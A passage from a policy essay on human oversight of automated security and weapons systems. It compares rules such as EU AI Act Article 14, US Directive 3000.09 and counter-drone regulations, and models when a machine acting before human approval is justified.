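A large majority of states wanted a stronger result. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in favor of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from the United States and Russia. The text itself will also need consensus, which gives those governments another chance to weaken it.

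The negotiators also have to choose between competing phrases. According to a comparison on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025. NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", while British military policy uses both "appropriate human oversight" and "meaningful human control". A text that adopted one of these phrases without defining it would probably let each government continue as before.

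Even a binding agreement would not by itself apply to security tools such as police robots or guards' drones, because the convention covers armed conflict.

### Approval, intervention and testing compared

The rules differ most in how they would establish that a person really has control.

| Rule | Must a person approve each action? | Must a person be able to intervene? | How must control be tested? |
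| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No | Yes, and halt the system safely | Not specified |
| EU two-person check | Two people confirm each match, unless the law makes an exception | Yes, as for other high-risk systems | Not specified |
| California's AB 481 | No, a council approves the policy | Left to the local policy | Yearly reports, but no test of operators |
| San Francisco's abandoned policy | Yes, a senior official for each lethal use | Yes, because people drove the robot | Yearly reports under AB 481 |
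| US Directive 3000.09 | No | Operators must have clear ways to switch functions off | Realistic trials of the weapon |
| US Senate committee's draft | No | Yes, and take manual control | Realistic trials, and a record of failures and near misses |
| Geneva decision | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

Article 14 describes well the abilities an overseer needs but does not specify how to prove that someone has them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. An inspector with a checklist would confirm that the system has a stop button and that the operator attended a course. An experiment would measure how many of the system's mistakes the operator catches, for example by planting some.

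Companies will probably prefer checklists because they are cheap and give a clear answer, but Kenwood's reviewers would probably have passed one. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a guideline on Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*. Before the duties take effect in 2027, regulators could use such documents to ask for drills that include the police response.

The Pentagon's directive is stronger on testing. It requires realistic trials against opponents who adapt, and new tests when the system changes, which would catch some of the problems software updates can cause. But these trials mainly test whether the weapon works as its commanders intend. The directive sets no pass mark for how many of the weapon's mistakes an operator must catch.

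Testing also requires staff. The Senate committee's draft would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

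## When should a machine be allowed to act before a person approves?

A machine should act without prior approval only when waiting for a person is likely to do more harm than the machine's mistakes. Disconnecting a hacked laptop from its network usually meets this standard, and using force against a person almost never does. Many cases in between depend on whether someone can undo the action.

### Threats that are faster than people

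Prior approval helps only if the person can answer before the harm is done. On 30 January 2024, the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group, fired a cruise missile that came within a mile of the American destroyer USS *Gravely* before the ship's automatic gun destroyed it, according to GunMag Warehouse's *The U.S. Navy's Last Line of Defense*. A missile flying at just under the speed of sound covers a mile in about five seconds. In that time, a sailor would have had to notice a request for approval, look at the evidence and answer, and the gun would have had to hit the missile.

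Attacks on computer networks can also be very fast. Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised computer to others on the same network. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells cyber defences, puts the average for criminal attacks in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. An analyst who opens the alert promptly can approve a response within 29 minutes, but could hardly do so within 27 seconds.

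When a threat moves faster than a person can approve a response, requiring approval amounts to deciding not to respond. This is the best argument against always requiring approval first, but it applies only to threats that fast. It does not justify locking the bus depot's gates automatically if someone walking from the fence to the chargers takes a minute to get there, because the operator has time to look.

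### Weighing delay against mistakes

Six quantities determine whether it is better for the machine to act first or to ask.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p | Chance that the threat is real | Varies |
| F | Cost of acting when there is no threat | 1 or 1,000 |
| M | Cost of missing a real threat | 100 |
| D | Loss from responding late to a real threat | 5 |
| m | Chance that the reviewer rejects a real threat | 0.05 |
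| f | Chance that the reviewer approves action against a false one | 0.1 |

If the machine acts first, it does harm only when the threat is false, so the average cost is (1 − p)F. If it asks first, a false threat does harm only when the reviewer wrongly approves the action, which costs (1 − p)fF on average. A real threat costs D because of the delay, plus M if the reviewer rejects it, which averages p(D + mM). Acting first is therefore better only if

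(1 − p)F < (1 − p)fF + p(D + mM)

which simplifies to

(1 − p)(1 − f)F < p(D + mM)

The left side is the harm the reviewer would prevent, and the right side is the harm waiting for the reviewer would cause. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* uses the same kind of calculation to decide whether a person or a machine is better suited to detecting failures.

With the example values, D + mM is 5 + 0.05 × 100, or 10. Suppose wrongly locking a gate does 1 unit of harm. Locking it before a person approves is then better if 0.9(1 − p) is less than 10p, which happens when p exceeds about 8 per cent. If wrongly striking a person does 1,000 units of harm, striking first is better only if 900(1 − p) is less than 10p, so p must exceed about 99 per cent. These values are only illustrative, and someone who thinks wrongly locking the gate is ten times worse would get a threshold of 47 per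 cent for it.

For many detectors, not even 8 per cent of alarms are real. Just under 1 per cent of the alarms from the railway station's gun detector were real, so it should not lock a gate by itself. Each site has to estimate p from its own alarms.

### What the calculation leaves out

Software often reports its own probability, but using it as p can be a serious mistake. The software reportedly gave the false alert at Kenwood High School a probability of 90 per cent, although fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts that reached the district required a call to the police. With the example values, a p of 90 per cent would justify acting first even if the loss from a mistake were almost 100, while a p of 1 per cent would justify it only if the loss were about 0.1 or less. Alerts with high scores may be right more often than average, but somebody has to check this before a machine acts on the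 score.

A threshold of 99 per cent is also hard to verify. To be 95 per cent confident that at least 99 per cent of a system's alerts are real, a tester would need about 300 alerts in a row without a false one. A large software company can collect that many, but no depot will face 300 armed attackers. Testers can't measure the figure with staged attacks, because they themselves decide what share of the test cases are attacks.

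Poor oversight makes acting first look better. If overloaded operators approve nine in ten false threats instead of one in ten, the threshold for striking a person without approval falls from 99 to 91 per cent, because their review prevents fewer mistaken strikes. A company could justify removing its operators by first giving them too much to do. The fair comparison is between acting first and waiting for a reviewer who has the time and evidence the job requires.

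A company would do better to remove an action from the system's options when having a person review it does more harm than good. If a mistake costs 1,000 and the reviewer approves one in ten false threats, this happens when no more than half of the proposals respond to real threats.

The calculation also adds up losses regardless of who bears them. The bus company benefits from a fast lock-in, while the electrician suffers from a wrong one, so the company has a reason to set F too low. The electrician may also have a right not to be locked in, whatever the company would save, and somebody has to be accountable for the harm. For these reasons, a system can pass the test and still be unacceptable.

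### Isolating a laptop, a camera or a door

Automatic containment cuts an infected computer or a stolen account off from the rest of a network. Microsoft describes an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, in which Microsoft's software detected malicious code on a computer and isolated the computer within 128 seconds, without an analyst's approval. The software took 102 of those seconds to reach its decision, so an intruder who broke out in 27 seconds would have beaten it too. Microsoft suggests that waiting for a person could have let the attacker steal passwords. That is plausible, but Microsoft chose which case to publish, and we can't tell how quickly an analyst would have acted.

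The argument for isolating an ordinary office computer is strong even without that case. According to Microsoft's documentation, at least 99 per cent of the detections that trigger containment are correct. If p is 99 per cent, the example values justify acting first whenever the harm from a mistake is below 1,100, and the harm from an employee losing their connection for an hour is far below that. Staff can also undo every action. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reported that isolation, which was still in preview in May 2026, ends automatically after a set time.

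In a control room, the same action can do much more harm. Cameras, door controllers and video recorders are also computers on a network. *AI agents in physical security* quotes Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender, who warns that a mistake there can mean "a locked door, a blind camera". Suppose the depot's operator is downloading video of the figure at the fence, and the containment software mistakes the large transfer for data theft. The software then isolates the video recorder, and the operator loses sight of the figure.

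Attackers can also try to cause such mistakes. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a warning from the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, that attackers could sometimes use automatic containment against the organisation running it. A site that tests its software only on accidental false alarms will therefore overestimate p.

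*AI agents in physical security* recommends matching the level of review to an action's consequences. Software could open a repair ticket for an outdated camera by itself, but isolating a door controller or disconnecting a camera should require stronger review. The software can make this distinction only if someone has recorded which device is which. Zugec thinks missing records of this kind are a bigger obstacle to full automation than the limits of the AI's abilities.

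Microsoft already makes some of these distinctions. Isolation currently covers only workstations, and the company uses narrower blocking for critical equipment. An earlier version of automatic disruption excluded key systems entirely, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender 365*, because wrongly isolating one could seriously disrupt a business. But a small site may run its camera software on an ordinary workstation. Customers can exclude individual devices, though Microsoft advises against this because it weakens protection. A site whose doors or cameras depend on one computer has a good reason to exclude it anyway, if someone is on call to decide whether to isolate it.

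### Who can bring down a drone?

American state and local police can now bring down dangerous drones, but a person has to decide each time. Until December 2025, only a few federal agencies had this power, because jamming or destroying a drone can break laws that protect aircraft and communications. The SAFER SKIES Act, part of the defence authorisation act for 2026, extended it to state and local police and prison agencies until the end of 2031. *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*, the section of the U.S. Code it amended, allows them to take control of a drone, disrupt its signals or use reasonable force to destroy it. The drone must pose a credible threat, for example to people, a large public event, critical infrastructure or a prison. Officers need federal training, and agencies may use only approved types of equipment.

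The Department of Homeland Security's *6 CFR Part 124*, which implements the law, is one of the few rules that require a human in the loop for every action. A certified officer must judge in real time that the particular drone is a threat, and a history of drones at the same place is not enough. The officer must personally give the command to jam, seize or destroy the drone, and must use the least disruptive method that works. The officer must not act if doing so would be more dangerous than the drone, for instance because of falling debris.

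The rule also makes an action easier to stop than to start. A commander can order the officer to hold back but cannot order an action the officer considers unjustified, and the agency may not punish an officer who declines in good faith. Few control-room operators have such clear protection when they refuse.

A senior official makes part of the decision before each operation by signing a plan that covers the place, dates and equipment. A plan can last up to 30 days, or up to 365 at a fixed site such as a prison. The plan allows the agency to set up a jammer at the approved place, but the officer still has to decide whether to use it on a drone.

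Private guards do not have these powers. Contractors may maintain the equipment but not operate it against a drone, so the bus depot's security firm would have to call the police. Few police forces could help, because the FBI's training centre had trained only 61 officers from 46 agencies by 1 July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026). ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026) reports that federal agencies had recorded more than 600 drone incursions into restricted airspace around World Cup venues by 20 June.

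Most of those 600 drones probably belonged to careless hobbyists, which is a strong reason to have a person judge each one. A mistake can also harm people who have nothing to do with the drone. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio, gave police 180 days' permission to use approved jammers. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, objected in August that the order did not address interference with lawful communications, and wanted a monitored pilot programme first, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). F should include such harm to bystanders, for example if a jammer stops a spectator from calling an ambulance.

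The requirement for a personal command will become harder to meet as drones get faster and more numerous. A drone flying at 20 metres per second takes 50 seconds to cover a kilometre. If ten arrive together, one officer has five seconds for each. Bill Edwards, director of counter-drone operations at the contractor ENSCO, predicts in Small Wars Journal's *Disciplined Autonomy* (2026) that by 2035 defence against drones will be too fast for human reactions, and that people will set its aims and limits beforehand. But he also warns that most automation failures occur when organisations delegate decisions too early to gain speed. Letting an officer give one command against a group of drones would save time without letting the machine choose the targets, though it is unclear whether the current rule permits this.

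### A ship's last defence

The gun that saved the *Gravely* was a Phalanx. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15*, it automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages missiles that have got past a ship's other defences. Military Machine, an enthusiast site, says an automatic engagement lasts about two seconds.

If waiting for approval means the missile will certainly hit, the reviewer makes no difference and the test becomes (1 − p)F < pM. Suppose a hit would kill 30 sailors, while a mistaken shot would kill two people in a friendly aircraft. If only deaths count, the gun should fire once p exceeds 2/32, or about 6 per cent. It would then fire at aircraft up to 94 per cent likely to be friendly, which no navy could expect its allies' pilots to accept.

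The argument for an automatic gun therefore depends on p being very high, and the crew can influence p by choosing when to switch on the automatic mode. On the open sea during an attack, an object racing towards the ship at low altitude is very unlikely to be harmless. In an exercise with friendly aircraft nearby, a similar radar signal is much weaker evidence of a threat. A Phalanx once opened fire on a friendly American jet, according to National Security Journal. When there is more time, the crew can use a newer version's control stations to identify a target visually before the gun engages it, according to *Last line of defense* by RTX, the manufacturer.

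### Advance limits, vetoes and holding actions

People can still control a machine that doesn't wait for approval. They can authorise its actions in advance, keep a chance to veto them, or limit it to temporary actions while they decide.

| Arrangement | If nobody answers | Where it suits | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advance authorisation within set limits | The machine acts | Very fast threats that closely resemble one another | The limits may not fit the case |
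| Veto period | The machine acts when the time runs out | Mistakes that a person can recognise in seconds | A busy operator may miss the deadline |
| Reversible holding action | The action ends or passes to another person | Actions that do little harm while they last | The hold itself may hurt someone |

Advance authorisation is safest when its limits are narrow. They can specify the place, the hours, the type of target and what the machine may do to it. A limit on the number of actions would also help. For example, containment software might need a person's approval to isolate more than three devices in an hour. This would prevent a faulty update, or an attacker who provoked false alarms, from disabling the whole site.

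A veto period is useful only if the operator has time to use it. Suppose the operator reviews 60 of 100 false alarms before the time runs out, and recognises 90 per cent of those as false. The veto then stops 54 wrongful actions, whereas requiring the same operator's prior approval would stop 90. A longer veto period would catch more mistakes but delay the response to real threats. If a real threat would do its damage before the operator could finish a careful check, a veto period offers little more control than authorising the machine to act in advance.

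A holding action reduces the harm a mistake can do. Suppose that wrongly cutting the power to the depot's whole charging yard does 50 units of harm, because the town loses its morning buses. With the other example values unchanged, the software should cut the power before the operator approves only if p exceeds 82 per cent. If it cuts only the charger nearest the figure for two minutes, a mistake might do 2 units of harm, and the threshold falls to 15 per cent. This assumes that the smaller cut gives enough protection while the operator looks.

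The hold needs a time limit, or it will become permanent if nobody reviews it. But a real attacker can be released when the limit expires, so if nobody has reviewed a hold on something dangerous, it should pass to a supervisor before then.

Holding actions are better suited to equipment than to people. An employee can reconnect an isolated laptop, but locking an electrician inside a depot for two minutes is already detention, and it could be fatal in a fire. The depot's software could instead close the gate to incoming vehicles and leave the pedestrian exit open. Striking a person cannot be a holding action, because releasing them afterwards does not undo the injury.

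### Deciding about cases nobody has seen yet

In all three arrangements, people make at least part of the decision in advance, and often they will never see the case itself. The official who signs a one-year counter-drone plan in January knows nothing about a drone that appears in November. The engineer who sets the threshold for containment may never have heard of the bus depot. The person who designs a veto period decides beforehand that an operator's silence will count as consent.

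Rules set in advance can go badly wrong. The Patriot's software defined anti-radiation missiles broadly, and the people who chose that definition influenced the decision to fire on a British Tornado long before the aircraft took off. They could not see the Tornado when they made their choice, and the crew who had to decide about it were unable to change the definition.

Defenders of advance decisions can reply that an operator with five seconds to decide barely sees the case either. The people who write a rule beforehand have time to consult others, test it on thousands of recorded cases and reject it if it fails. Fire sprinklers follow a rule set in advance, and few people would want an operator to have to approve each activation.

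The reply is convincing when the details of a case would rarely change the answer. A sailor could learn little about a missile five seconds away that would be a reason not to shoot it down. The details matter far more when a figure appears at a fence, because the person could be a thief, an electrician or someone injured. Someone writing a rule months earlier could not know about details such as a change of shift that afternoon. Advance authorisation is therefore easiest to defend for missiles and infected laptops, and hardest to defend for force against people. Holding actions meet the objection best, because someone who can look at the particular case still makes the final decision.

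People who decide in advance can also learn from the cases they did not foresee, if they have to review what the machine did. The counter-drone law provides for such review by requiring agencies to report each action within 48 hours, even though an officer approves every one. The federal rule also forbids open-ended plans, so a senior official has to reconsider each plan at least once a year, even at a prison that needs permanent protection.
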